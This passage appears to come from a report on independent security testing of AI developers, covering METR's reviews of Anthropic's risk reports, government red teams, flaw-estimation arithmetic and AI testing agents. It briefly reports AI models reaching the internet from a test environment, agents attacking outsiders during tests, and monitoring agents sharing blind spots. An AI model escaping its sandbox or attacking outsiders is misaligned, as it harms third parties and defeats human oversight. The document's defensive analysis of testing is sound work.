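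Two documents that METR published on 5 November are a better test. They concern the risk that AI will speed up AI research, and METR had extensive private data for both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. This is a fairly important disagreement, and outsiders would have had much less evidence for it from the public report alone.

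The public can't check most of the reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table is close to a register of exclusions for the report, and it lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

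METR had already disagreed with Anthropic before getting this access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report using some private material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The models and the evidence changed between the two reviews, so comparing the reviews can't isolate the effect of closer access.

Responding to an outside group's request can expose a gap before the group starts its work. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

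In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can yet do real auditing, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to treating METR's general conclusions as safety certification. It applies less to exclusions, because an outsider with enough access can establish whether anyone has tested a server, a monitor or an internet connection.

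### Government red teams, and whether tests find real flaws

Private testers can't fully imitate the best-resourced states, whose hackers may be able to exploit secret software flaws and use human agents. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July 2026, therefore proposes red teams led or assisted by governments, which can use intelligence about real attackers. It suggests that near-continuous testing might be worth more than occasional exercises. One of its precedents is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at each operating reactor site.

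CISA's legal power to test federal agencies without their consent doesn't extend to private AI companies. According to the agenda, a government programme would need rules for agreeing the scope, handling sensitive findings and making sure companies fix the problems found. A company might also hesitate to show its weaknesses to a government that regulates it or buys from it.

More than 20 experts took part in the process that set the priorities. Specifications for top-level red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and methods for assessing companies' security ranked seventh for importance. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. Irregular also built the environment from which Anthropic's models reached the internet, so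 testing firms need outside checks as well.

The agenda calls for research on the more basic question of whether security assessments of AI work at all. Researchers would have to find out whether the tests identify real vulnerabilities, whether different testers reach similar results, and whether organisations that do well on the tests go on to have fewer incidents. Without such studies, widening the scope of an assessment might make the report longer while giving a false sense of security.

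The bank could run a small study of this kind by hiring two teams to test the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together they found 16, so about 4 probably remain. But if neither team had permission to examine the firmware, the estimate would leave out every flaw there, however closely the two lists agreed.

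### Depth, cost, secrecy and live systems

A wider scope takes time from deeper work, but checking an assumption is usually quicker than searching for unknown flaws. If the bank has 30 days, its testers could spend 24 on the tools and credentials, and one on each of the six pairs the register assigns. A day is enough to see whether the tools will open another customer's record, but not to find a new flaw in an inference server, so the bank would have to describe the server result as a check and not a full test.

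The cost of outside scrutiny varies widely. METR's three-week tests needed one or two people, while Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such work or what information embedded evaluators should receive. Few firms that build products on AI models could pay for anything similar, and most will depend on what their suppliers' evaluators publish.

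Companies have reason to worry about secrecy, because every outsider with access could leak information. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. *AI Security Priorities* accepts that testers must protect trade secrets but argues that secrecy shouldn't limit the scope of testing for high-risk systems. It recommends vetting assessors, setting strict rules for handling data, and giving different readers different amounts of detail. A company that follows this advice can let testers examine a component without making the findings public.

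The danger to live systems is harder to remove, but testers can often choose a harmless target. Two employees of the bank could open accounts with £10 in each to test whether the assistant's live credential gives access to other people's records. A tester would log in as one of them and try to reach the other's account. This would test the real credential without exposing any customer's records. A harmless target wouldn't make every test safe, since a Rowhammer attack might still ruin a graphics card.

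### Do AI testing agents make wide scopes cheaper?

AI agents can already do some of the work that used to make wide scopes expensive. Moore's firmware study and METR's review of the attack on Hugging Face both relied on such agents. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that tools could soon check for badly configured infrastructure, supply chain weaknesses and poor access controls on model weights, but that some other kinds of automated assessment will need years of research.

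How much time the bank saves by using agents depends on how long each part of a test takes. Suppose testing one pair takes ten days: two to get permission, two to build a safe environment, four to attack and two to check the findings. If agents reduced the attack time to almost nothing, the test would still take six days, a saving of 40%. A retest using the same permission and environment would fall from six days to two, a saving of two thirds. Agents may therefore help most with repeated tests, such as those run after every change to the model or a tool description. The agents' computing power also costs money.

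An agent may also miss the same things as the model it is testing. *AI Security Priorities* warns that agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots and may fall for the same hostile inputs. The warning is about agents that approve one another's actions, but it applies equally to an agent that judges whether another's behaviour is dangerous. Using a model from a different developer would only partly solve the problem, so people should still review a sample of the results and design some of the attacks.

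Agents may attack outsiders during a test, as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and AISI's agents did in 2026. Human testers seldom pose this risk. Anthropic's practices for outside testers would help contain the agents, but a sealed environment adds to the cost of setting up a test.

Finally, someone has to repair the flaws the agents find. *AI Security Priorities* gives the example of a two-week deadline for urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones, followed by a retest. If agents reported 60 serious flaws a month and the bank's staff could fix 40, the backlog would reach 240 after a year. The bank would know about many more of its weaknesses, but an attacker could still exploit the ones it hadn't repaired.
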